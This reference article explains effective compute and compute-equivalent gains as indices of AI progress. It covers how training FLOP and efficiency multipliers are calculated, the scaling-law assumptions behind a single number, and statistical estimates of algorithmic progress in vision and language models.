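# Effective compute and compute-equivalent gains as an index of AI capability

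## What effective compute measures and how it is calculated

Effective compute measures the inputs to an artificial intelligence model's training. It is the amount of computation used in training, multiplied by a factor for how much better the training methods are than a reference method, usually an older one. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can therefore differ widely in effective compute. Researchers use the measure to separate progress due to bigger computers from progress due to better methods, and at least one company, Anthropic, has used it to decide when a new model needs another round of safety tests. A related measure, the *compute-equivalent gain* (CEG), expresses the benefit of a single improvement as the factor by which training computation would have to grow to match it.

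Most of the models in question are large language models, neural networks that learn to predict text. Each has a very large number of adjustable values, called *parameters*. During *pretraining*, the network processes a huge body of text split into short pieces called *tokens*, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the network's predictions of the next token. In *post-training*, the developer then teaches the model to follow instructions, to reason at length before answering, or to use tools such as a web browser.

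### Counting the computation

The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP in the training run. It differs from FLOP/s, the number of FLOP a chip performs each second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one NVIDIA A100 chip, which performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP in a week at a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s.

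Nobody tallies the steps one at a time. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues from a research group that tracks trends in AI, sets out two shortcuts. One starts from the design of the network. When the network makes a prediction, each connection in it costs two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so a full training step takes three times the work of the prediction alone. In a language model the number of connections is roughly the number of parameters, which gives the usual rule of thumb:

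training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission (2025) covers this approach in an annex to its guidelines on the EU's AI Act. PPC Land, in *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, reports one of the worked examples, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The guidelines give a figure of 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches 6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²).

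The other shortcut multiplies the number of chips by the training time, the chip's peak speed and the share of that peak the chips achieve. Sevilla and colleagues suggest a share of 30% for large language models. In the guidelines' second example, a model that took 370,000 chip-hours on NVIDIA's H100 used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 490 trillion operations per second per chip.

Both estimates are rough. The factor of six, for instance, leaves out computation that grows with the length of the text the model processes at once, which Epoch AI includes in a more careful layer-by-layer count. Such errors hardly matter for most purposes, because training compute spans so many orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and at that pace a 30% error equals about two months of growth.

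### Measuring the result

To say that one method is better than another, a researcher needs some measure of performance. The most common in this literature is *pretraining loss*, which records how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. For each token in the held-out text, one takes the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, and then averages the negative logarithms:

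loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token *i* given the tokens before it)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of ln 4, about 1.39, and a *perplexity* of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options each time. Lower is better for both. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) treats loss and perplexity as equivalent and describes pretraining as training a compressor, since whatever predicts text well can also compress it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

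Losses are comparable only when they are measured under the same conditions. When OpenAI published figures for 13 of its models in November 2026, it measured every model on the same held-out dataset from its own codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*) points out that a different dataset, or a different way of splitting text into tokens, would give different scores, so comparing figures from different companies means little.

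Two other measures of capability come up repeatedly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, estimated statistically from its results on many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, 166, in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. The *time horizon*, from the evaluation group METR, is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. An episode of the podcast AXRP (2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

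### From performance back to compute

With a measure of performance in hand, the definition is short:

effective compute = efficiency multiplier × training compute

The *efficiency multiplier* is the factor by which a better method cuts the training compute needed for a given level of performance. Suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, and a new method reaches the same loss with an eighth of that. The multiplier is 8. If the developer then uses the new method to train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the original compute, that model's effective compute is 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 80 times that of the old model. The new model should therefore perform about as well as a model trained with the old method on 80 times the original compute. This prediction is usually untested, because nobody has trained that old-method model.

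*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two conversions, first from money to operations and then from operations to performance. Hardware prices affect the first, so cheaper chips raise effective compute only because a given budget buys more training compute. The multiplier applies to the second conversion and covers algorithms and data, not chip prices.

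In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho uses a graph to explain two ways of reading a gain in efficiency. The graph shows training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis. The old method traces a rising line, and a better method shifts that line to the left. The horizontal distance between the lines shows how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. The vertical distance shows how much more capability the same compute yields, which can be expressed in compute by finding how much the old method would need to reach that higher level.

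Both readings give the same factor if the two lines are parallel; otherwise, the factor depends on which reading is used. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes two questions: how much more compute 2020 methods would need to match 2024 performance, and how much less compute 2024 methods would need to match 2020 performance. People often treat these as one question, though the answers may differ.

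The compute-equivalent gain applies the upward reading to one change at a time. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance of a model with training compute C, without the improvement.
2. Measure the performance of a model with the same C and the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that would bring a model without the improvement up to that higher level.
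4. Divide C′ by C.

If the unimproved model would need five times the compute to match the improved one, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) is 5. This result is specific to the model family and test used, and Davidson and colleagues warn that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark may not be equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute overall. For example, learning to use a calculator helps a model with arithmetic, whereas more pretraining tends to help with nearly everything.

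*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the gain more generally, as a function f(C) such that the new algorithm with compute C/f(C) matches the old algorithm with compute C. A single multiplier is the value of this function at one amount of compute, and the definition allows the value to differ at other amounts.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, but step 3 needs a curve of loss against compute. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), which compares optimizers (the routines that adjust a network's parameters during training), shows how researchers get one. They train models of increasing size with each optimizer, record the final losses, and join the points with straight lines. To rate a new optimizer at a given compute budget, they find the budget at which the baseline's line reaches the same loss. The multiplier is the ratio of the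 two budgets. If the new optimizer's loss is lower than any the baseline reached, they extend the baseline's line at the slope of its last segment.

A small change in loss can correspond to a large factor of compute, and the size of that factor is sensitive to the shape of the curve. In many scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, loss falls as a small power of compute. Suppose loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute, and a new method lowers loss by 5% at the same budget. The old method would need (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8, times the compute to match it. With an exponent of −0.04, it would need about 3.6 times the compute. The two fits might be hard to tell apart using only small models that span a narrow range of compute.

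### Origins in image recognition

Tracking AI progress in this way goes back to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), a paper from OpenAI. Computer scientists had long rated sorting algorithms by the number of steps they take to sort a list, but research on neural networks mostly reported new records in accuracy and ignored the training compute used to reach them. Hernandez and Brown held accuracy constant and measured how the training compute needed to reach it had changed.

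Hernandez and Brown used the accuracy of AlexNet, the network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012, as their target. On ImageNet, a standard image recognition test, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1% of the time. The researchers trained a series of later networks, mostly from public code, and counted the operations each needed to reach that level. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen by a factor of 44, so efficiency had doubled about every 16 months. Over the same period, Moore's law, the historical trend in chips, would have given an 11-fold improvement.

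| Network | Date | Training compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy (FLOP) | Reduction | From fewer passes through the data | From less work per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 2.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 6.1 × 10¹⁶ | 4.3 | 11 | 0.38 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 2.4 × 10¹⁶ | 11 | 8.2 | 1.35 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ | 21 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 1.0 × 10¹⁶ | 25 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
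| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 44 | 22 | 2.0 |

The figures in the compute column are converted from OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work. OpenAI compares the measure to adjusting dollars for inflation, because a fixed amount of compute achieved more in 2019 than in 2012.

The factor of 44 depends on how the networks were trained and which task was measured. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, and Hernandez and Brown note that the gain would have been 30 if training had stopped there. A smoother schedule for the size of the training steps often raised the measured efficiency of the newer networks by a factor of two to four, with little effect on their final accuracy. In machine translation, a different task, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell 61-fold in three years. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*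 (2022), Erdil and Besiroglu later argued that AlexNet's accuracy was a low threshold that tends to understate progress. They used their own statistical method and found that effective compute doubled roughly every nine months.

In a part of the paper they called more speculative than the rest, Hernandez and Brown multiplied the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and efficiency had risen 25-fold, so the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5 million-fold. This figure compares training the leading models of 2018 with scaling up the models of 2012 to the same capabilities, using more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a vast computer,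 but dropped the idea because nobody could observe it.

### Versions of the measure

Different writers put different things into the number, and the same model can have several values of effective compute as a result.

The narrowest version counts only the compute of the pretraining run and calculates the multiplier from pretraining loss. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used this version in *Algorithmic progress in language models* and found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halved about every eight months. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone, for good reasons. The known scaling laws described pretraining, later fine-tuning typically used around 1% as much compute, and other firms often repeated that fine-tuning many times on the same model.

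Those reasons have weakened. Pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, but developers now rely heavily on reasoning training and synthetic data. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's loss figures as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, which would mean that nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. A narrow version of effective compute would not have counted that progress. Among open-weight reasoning models, Ivanov (2026) found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that ECI scores at a fixed pretraining perplexity rose 52% as fast as scores at the frontier, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. It is uncertain whether the leading companies' private models behave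 the same way.

A broader version therefore includes the compute used in post-training and the resulting gains. Post-training doesn't change pretraining loss, so the multiplier has to be calculated from benchmarks or an index of them. Compute also becomes harder to account for. In *distillation*, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger "teacher" model, and analysts usually count only the small model's compute. Ho's essay for Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute, a nominal gain of more than thirtyfold. But distillation mainly lets a developer reach existing capabilities with less compute. A company whose largest training run used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to produce a model better than any it has, so this saving does not translate into more capability for the same compute.

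The broadest version of effective compute also includes inference compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. Because more inference compute often improves results, a model has no single performance level from which to calculate a multiplier. The UK's AI Security Institute found in *More compute, more capability* that raising the usual caps on how much inference compute an agent may use changes its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and even how fast the frontier appears to move. A multiplier that includes inference compute is therefore meaningful only with a stated inference budget.

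### Why people want an input measure

Testing models directly is an alternative, but once scores approach 100%, a test can no longer separate a good model from a better one. Hernandez and Brown observed that machines took 15 years to reach human level on MNIST, a test of reading handwritten digits, 7 years on ImageNet, and nine months on GLUE, a set of language tasks. Scores are also hard to compare, since a five-point rise from 94.99% to 99.99% is much harder to achieve than one from 89% to 94%. Compute has no upper limit, and increases in it can be compared as ratios at any scale.

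A developer can also estimate training compute before the run begins, months before there is a model to test. Heim and Koessler add that compute is easy to calculate and that outsiders such as cloud providers can verify it. These features made it attractive to regulators. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. Forecasters like compute because they can project spending on chips some years ahead. For example, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) scales training compute by an algorithmic multiplier and models time horizons as growing in proportion to the growth rate of compute, so slower compute growth means slower growth in time horizons.

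Effective compute has only some of these advantages. Heim and Koessler consider it a better proxy for risk than raw training compute, but much harder to measure. A developer can calculate training compute from a budget, but finding the multiplier requires training the model or a smaller related model, measuring its performance, and locating that performance on the old method's curve.

This dependence is clearest when a capability is new. The factor of 44 doesn't measure AlexNet's own advance, because no earlier system had matched its accuracy and nobody knows how much compute that would have taken. Hernandez and Brown guessed that simply enlarging DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, until it matched AlphaGo at Go could easily have taken a thousand times AlphaGo's compute or more. They thought such first-time advances probably made up a larger part of progress than the savings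 they could measure.

This problem is larger in forecasts of AI that surpasses people at most tasks. A forecaster can specify a system with a thousand times the effective compute of today's best model, and even estimate when a company could afford to train it. But the multiplier in that figure summarizes performance that people have already observed, and nobody has observed how such a system performs. The rest of this reference examines how much anyone can infer from the figure about what the system could do.

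## What has to be true for one number to work

Effective compute is a model's training compute times an efficiency multiplier that measures the quality of its methods. One number can replace these two only if they affect performance solely through their product. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and a multiplier of 10 must perform as well as one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and a multiplier of 1, and the same must hold for every other combination with that product.

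In symbols, performance = g(A × T), where T is training compute, A is the efficiency multiplier and g is any function that rises with its input. A and T must affect performance only through their product. Since log(A × T) = log A + log T, a better method shifts the curve of performance against log compute sideways without changing its shape.

Researchers rely on this assumption when they lack direct evidence. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how AI might speed up AI research, so they need to know how much a gain in algorithmic efficiency raises capability. Their data relate capability only to training compute, with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rising by about 15 points for each tenfold increase. If capability depends only on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, a tenfold gain in efficiency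 must also raise scores by about 15 points, and they use that value.

A more literal version sets capability equal to A × T, so that researchers can calculate A by dividing capability by compute. Economists measure technological progress in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital do not explain. Any mistake about the effect of compute then ends up in A. Cunningham and colleagues consider this formula wrong for AI and give an extreme alternative to show how it could fail:

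capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T is 100 in some unit. Raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A again to 1,000 adds no capability until the developer buys more compute, although the product formula would show another tenfold gain.

Effective compute can also fail as a single number when data runs short. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho and colleagues multiply a model's parameters by one efficiency factor and its training data by another, then put the results into a standard scaling law. Because training compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, effective compute is the actual compute times both factors. Loss depends on this product alone if the developer can choose freely between a larger model and more data. A developer who has run out of good text does not have that choice, and would gain more from a method that halves the need for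 data than from one that halves the need for parameters.

Two equal amounts of compute may not be interchangeable. Some calculations in a training run can happen at the same time on many chips, while others must wait for an earlier result. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, acknowledges that effective compute ignores this difference. It uses the concept anyway, as a simplification that major AI companies also use in their planning.

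### Three kinds of improvement

A common scaling law makes the product assumption easier to examine:

L = E + B × C^(−a)

In the formula L = E + B × C^(−a), L is the pretraining loss, C is training compute, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. More compute shrinks the other term, B × C^(−a), and the exponent a sets how fast. A new method can lower B, raise a or lower E, and each change affects the multiplier differently.

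Suppose the new method lowers B to B′. To match its loss at compute C, the old method needs some larger amount C\*, for which B × C\*^(−a) = B′ × C^(−a). Rearranging gives the multiplier:

C\*/C = (B/B′)^(1/a)

The right-hand side does not contain C, so the multiplier is the same at every scale, which is the parallel shift that the product assumption requires. With a = 0.05, a method that cuts B by 10% has a multiplier of (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8, whether the run uses 10¹⁸ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

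Only the loss above the floor counts in this calculation, so the same percentage cut in total loss can correspond to different increases in compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* fitted a floor of about 1.9 and an exponent of about 0.093 to a modern language model design. With those values, a 5% cut from a loss of 3.9 is equivalent to using about 3 times the compute. A 5% cut from 2.4 is equivalent to using about 19 times the compute, because it removes nearly a quarter of the loss above the floor.

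Now suppose the method raises the exponent from a to a′, while E and B stay fixed. The two curves cross at some amount of compute C₀, and it is simplest to measure compute from there, writing the old curve as E + B × (C/C₀)^(−a) and the new one with a′ in place of a. Matching the losses gives:

C\*/C = (C/C₀)^(a′/a − 1)

This multiplier depends on C. If the exponent goes from 0.05 to 0.055 and the curves cross at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the multiplier is (C/10¹⁸)^0.1. It is about 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 5 at 10²⁵. Below the crossing point it is less than 1, so the new method is worse. A researcher who tested the method only at 10¹⁶ FLOP would find a multiplier of 0.63 and might well abandon the method.

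*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports a difference in exponents between two generations of language model design, which the section on controlled training experiments covers. A multiplier can also vary with scale for other reasons. Forethought's August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The model must already get some answers right to earn any reward, so the method may do little for a small model and a great deal for a large one. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which found that filtering poor text out of the training data helps small runs, but that with enough compute it is best to filter nothing.

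Finally, suppose the method lowers the floor from E to E′, with B and a unchanged. Let R be the loss that the new method still has above its own floor at compute C, and let D = E − E′. The old method can match it only by getting to within R − D of the old floor, so:

C\*/C = (R/(R − D))^(1/a)

If a = 0.05 and the floor drops by 0.1, the multiplier is about 8 when R is 1.0, 87 when R is 0.5, and about a million when R is 0.2. When R falls to 0.1, the new method has reached the old floor and the formula divides by zero. From there on, no amount of compute lets the old method catch up, so the multiplier is undefined or, loosely, infinite.

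How often this happens depends on what one measures. For pretraining loss, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the floor as the remaining unpredictability of the text, which should be the same for every model tested on it. Its fits gave a floor close to 1.9 for all three designs tested. But a method can also have its own limit. A model that can process only the last hundred words of a document can't use information from the first page, however much compute goes into its training. Such limits are common on practical tasks. For example, a model without web access can't report this morning's news, so a search tool has no finite compute-equivalent gain on that task.

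### Which task, which level, which reference

In *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, Anson Ho lists several puzzles, most of which arise because real improvements are not parallel shifts.

It isn't obvious what to measure, because progress could look different on two collections of test text, and more so on two kinds of ability. Ho contrasts perplexity, which fell fairly steadily, with context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Context length grew slowly until about 2022, then dramatically after the appearance of a faster way to compute attention, a central operation in these models. Someone tracking context length would date the progress quite differently from someone tracking perplexity.

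One number can cover every task only if a method has the same multiplier on all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the statistical method behind the ECI and reports that models differ in their strengths. Several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than their scores predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the images. The single score still predicted most results well, but it is an average whose weights depend on which benchmarks are included. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both would nearly double its weight.

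The measured gain also depends on the level of performance chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* estimated that the compute needed on ImageNet halved every 7.7 months for 60% accuracy, every 5.4 months for 84%, and every 0.67 months, or about 20 days, for 88%. Old networks can easily reach a low target with more compute, so better methods seem to contribute little. If the target is high, old networks may need arbitrary amounts of compute, and nearly all the improvement is attributed to the new methods. Fitting a statistical model to every level at once avoids having to choose one, but Ho points out that this needs a lot of data and assumes a scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly true.

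Ho's other question, whether to scale the old methods up or the new ones down, makes no difference for a method that lowers B. For the method above that raises the exponent from 0.05 to 0.055, the two answers differ:

| Compute of the run to match (FLOP) | Extra compute the old method needs to match the new | Compute the new method saves in matching the old |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 0.63× | 0.66× |
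| 10¹⁸ | 1× | 1× |
| 10²⁰ | 1.6× | 1.5× |
| 10²² | 2.5× | 2.3× |
| 10²⁵ | 5.0× | 4.3× |

The gap is small here because the exponents are close. It becomes extreme when a new method lowers the floor, because the old method may then never match the new one, while the new one can always match the old with finite compute. *GATE* makes the related point that, in practice, progress may be faster at reducing the compute needed for existing capabilities than at creating new ones, and effective compute does not distinguish between the two.

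The choice of reference method matters just as much, because it can determine whether measured progress is rapid or zero. Suppose again that researchers use the method with the higher exponent, and that they stop inventing new methods but keep increasing training compute 4.4-fold a year. The method's multiplier relative to the old method then grows by a factor of 4.4^0.1, or 16%, each year, but it stays at 1 if the method itself is the reference.

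*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* works through a more realistic case. It considers a series of increasingly large Transformers, the design behind today's language models. All of them use *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only part of the network. The reference can be the LSTM, an older kind of network, or a Transformer without mixture of experts. For the same series of models, the multiplier grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs but stays at 2 when measured against ordinary Transformers. Forethought cites later papers in which the gain from mixture of experts grows with compute, so zero growth is probably too low. Still, a growth rate in effective compute is hard to interpret unless its author names the reference.

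### Multiplying gains together

Forecasters often want to combine the multipliers for several improvements into one total. If one improvement has a multiplier of 2 and another has a multiplier of 3, they would multiply them to get 6. This is correct if each multiplier is the same at every scale and whether or not the other improvement is present.

When a multiplier varies with scale, multiplying the separate gains can give the wrong total even if the changes do not interfere with each other. Suppose one improvement is equivalent to 10 times as much compute at every scale, and the other is the change of exponent from 0.05 to 0.055. At 10²⁵ FLOP their separate multipliers are 10 and 5, and the product is 50. But with the first improvement, a run at 10²⁵ FLOP performs like one at 10²⁶, where the change of exponent is worth 6.3, so the total is 63.

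Interaction between components usually causes more trouble. Researchers often measure a component's value by *ablation*, which means removing it from a finished system and seeing how much worse the system gets. If two components give a fourfold gain together and nothing alone, removing either one loses the whole gain, so multiplying the two ablation results gives a sixteenfold total. If two components do the same job, ablations understate their combined gain, because removing either one has no effect while the other remains.

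*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a total gain of 21.7×, but the measured total was 7.9×. The suggested explanation is that swapping one part at a time exaggerates how much each part has improved, because an old part doesn't suit the newer parts around it. Similarly, a Model T engine would probably run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T.

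A component may have a multiplier only within a particular system. Hernandez and Brown note that batch normalization, which keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale, cut the compute needed to train one image recognition network 14-fold. When they removed it from another network, ShuffleNet, they couldn't get the network to learn at all. Taken at face value, this makes the multiplier for ShuffleNet infinite, though they suspected that more careful starting values would have helped the network learn.

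### Equal steps in compute, unequal steps in capability

FLOP have a true zero, and twice as many FLOP is twice as much computation, but capability has no such natural unit. A ranking of models gives only an *ordinal* scale, which shows which model is better but not by how much. Temperature in degrees Celsius is an *interval* scale because its zero is arbitrary but a rise from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as one from 20 to 30. People who treat each order of magnitude (OOM) of effective compute as an equal step forward assume that capability has an interval scale and is linear in log compute.

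Whether the gains from compute look constant or shrinking depends on the choice of scale. With a scaling-law exponent of 0.05, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 11% of the remaining loss above the floor. If that loss starts at 1.00, the next three increases reduce it to 0.89, 0.79 and 0.71. The reductions are equal as percentages but get smaller in absolute terms, and the data don't show whether equal percentage reductions or equal absolute reductions correspond to equal gains in ability.

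The ECI comes closer to an interval scale. It assumes that a model's benchmark result depends, through an S-shaped curve, on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty, or stretching the whole scale, does not change how well the curve fits the data, so Ho and colleagues fix the zero and the unit by convention, much as Celsius did. The gap sizes between models are meaningful only if the S-shaped curve is right. A different curve could stretch some parts of the scale and squeeze others while leaving the models in the same order.

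On this scale, capability rises roughly linearly with log compute. The Rosetta Stone paper gives the relation as score = k × log(compute) + b. A method that raises b by Δb multiplies effective compute by a constant exp(Δb/k), while a method that changes k has a multiplier that varies with the amount of compute. Ho and colleagues assumed a constant k because they had too little data to test whether it varies.

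They also concede that it is unclear what a given score means. One suggestion is to use a familiar improvement as the unit, such as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which was about 1.05 points on the paper's scale. Another is to convert scores into time horizons with a fitted exponential formula. By that formula, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 takes the horizon from about 4 minutes to 3 hours, and another step of the same size would take it to about 145 hours, more than three weeks of full-time work. The first step adds roughly 3 hours and the second 142, so the second is far larger for someone who cares about the longest project an AI can finish. Someone who cares about how many times longer the tasks have become would call the steps equal, and data on compute can't show which measure to use.

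### A new paradigm

Suppose that under a new training paradigm, each doubling of compute raised capability as much as a thousandfold increase does today. Developers using it might gain only two orders of magnitude of effective compute, by the new paradigm's standards, while their models improved enormously. One objection to effective compute is that it would not capture most of this progress.

The reply is that matched performance defines effective compute, so a large gain in capability must be a large gain in effective compute. In the example, doubling compute in the new paradigm has the same effect as increasing it by three orders of magnitude in the old one, so an increase of two orders of magnitude in the new paradigm matches about 20 in the old.

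The reply and the observation behind the objection are both correct, because their figures describe the same models using different reference methods. A forecast of "ten more OOMs" could therefore mean one OOM of growth under the new paradigm or ten under the old, which might differ by many years of work.

Keeping the old reference, however, makes very large gains impossible to measure directly. Twenty OOMs above a run of 10²⁶ FLOP is 10⁴⁶ FLOP, which is so far beyond any possible experiment that the figure would come entirely from extrapolating the old curve. If the old methods level off before they match the new ones, there is no figure at all. Hernandez and Brown consider the extreme case of comparing modern methods with brute-force search, where the factor is astronomically large. They doubt that such numbers mean much and recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute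 instead.

The reply also makes the link between effective compute and capability true by definition. If effective compute goes up whenever performance does, it can't explain why performance went up. The link can be tested only when someone works out the multiplier on one task or at one scale and applies it to another.

### Ordering, distance and extrapolation

The index is most reliable for ranking models. On a single task, a reference method that keeps improving with compute needs more compute to match a better model, so the better model gets a higher effective compute. Changing the reference method changes the figures but not the order. The order also stays the same whether or not the multiplier varies with scale or capability is measured in equal steps. However, the index can't rank models that the reference method can never match, because they all get an infinite value, and the order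 can differ from task to task.

Developers often measure a multiplier in small experiments and apply it to a large run, which can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one company trains a model with the old method and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while another uses the method with the higher exponent and 10²⁵ FLOP. A test at 10²⁰ FLOP gives a multiplier of 1.6, which puts the second model's effective compute at 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below the first model's. But at full scale the multiplier is 5, so the second model's effective compute is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and it is the better model.

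Measuring the distance between two models also requires a stated task, reference method and scale. Two models trained with the newer method on 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP differ in effective compute by a factor of 10 if the newer method is the reference, and by a factor of 12.6 if the older method is. Once these details are given, "ten times the effective compute" means that the reference method would need ten times as much computation to match one model on the task as to match the other. Working out how much more capable one model is than the other requires a separate curve relating compute to the ability in question.

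Extrapolation is the most demanding use of the index, because the multiplier has to stay constant, or change in a known way, beyond the range where anyone has measured it. Small errors grow quickly as compute increases. If the new exponent in the example were 0.0525 or 0.0575 instead of 0.055, the multiplier at 10²⁰ FLOP would be 1.3 or 2.0 instead of 1.6, a difference that a noisy experiment could easily miss. At 10²⁵ FLOP, it would be 2.2 or 11 instead of 5.

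Past multipliers also reflect what developers were trying to do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods that work best in large runs because their companies were building large runs. With a fixed compute budget, they might look for and find different methods, so the past pattern might not continue. Even an exact multiplier would only give a future model's effective compute. Predicting what the model could do would also require the relationship between compute and performance to hold at that level.

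## Statistical studies of past models

Most estimates of the efficiency multiplier come from models that companies and universities trained for other purposes. A researcher collects the training compute, release dates and test results of published models, then fits a formula that credits part of their improvement to compute and the rest to the passing of time. The simplest version is:

performance = a + k × ln(compute) + b × year

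In this formula, k is the gain from each unit of log compute within a given year, and b is the yearly gain at a given amount of compute. The ratio b/k is the increase in log compute that would produce the same gain as a year of better methods, so the multiplier grows by a factor of exp(b/k) each year. If b is 0.3 and k is 0.2, the factor is exp(1.5), or about 4.5.

The year is a proxy for everything other than compute that changed, including network designs, data quality and developers' familiarity with the tests. Because k is the same in every year, the formula assumes the parallel shift described in the previous section.

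A researcher needs models from the same year with very different amounts of compute, or models from different years with the same amount, to separate k from b. If compute grew by the same factor every year and every model followed that trend exactly, a higher k and a lower b would fit the data just as well. The leading models come close to this case. According to *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, time horizons and training compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025.

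### Estimates up to 2023

*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* uses a regression on a dataset of 124 image recognition models. Erdil and Besiroglu modeled accuracy as the product of two S-shaped curves, one for effective compute and one for effective data, and let both quantities grow with time. They included at most three models from any paper and excluded later re-implementations, which might benefit from newer software libraries. In their fit, a year of progress added 0.159 to effective compute and a unit of log compute added 0.154. A year of progress was therefore equivalent to 1.03 units of log compute, or about 2.8 times as much compute.

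Refitting the formula to resampled data gave a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months for the estimated nine-month halving time. This is equivalent to a compute saving of between 1.4-fold and tenfold each year. There was no clear saving in the number of images needed.

Erdil and Besiroglu also compared pairs of networks and divided the improvement from one to the other among algorithms, compute and data. The share assigned to each depends on which is changed first, so they averaged over every possible order, a method known as Shapley values. Algorithms accounted for 25–70% of the improvement, and compute for 30–55%.

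The standard estimate for language models comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who gathered published or newly measured results for over 400 models on Penn Treebank and two collections of Wikipedia text. They had the necessary dates, parameter counts and dataset sizes for 231 of these models, released between 2012 and 2023. They tried about 90 versions of their formula and judged each by how well it predicted the loss of a model left out of the fit. In the version they chose, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a 2.7-fold reduction per year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold, and is the source of the common figure of "threefold a year".

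Even that interval depends on the choice of formula. Pooling the ten best versions of the formula widened the range of halving times to 1.5–17.6 months. Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI gives a later calculation with updated data. The central estimate is still threefold a year, but the interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

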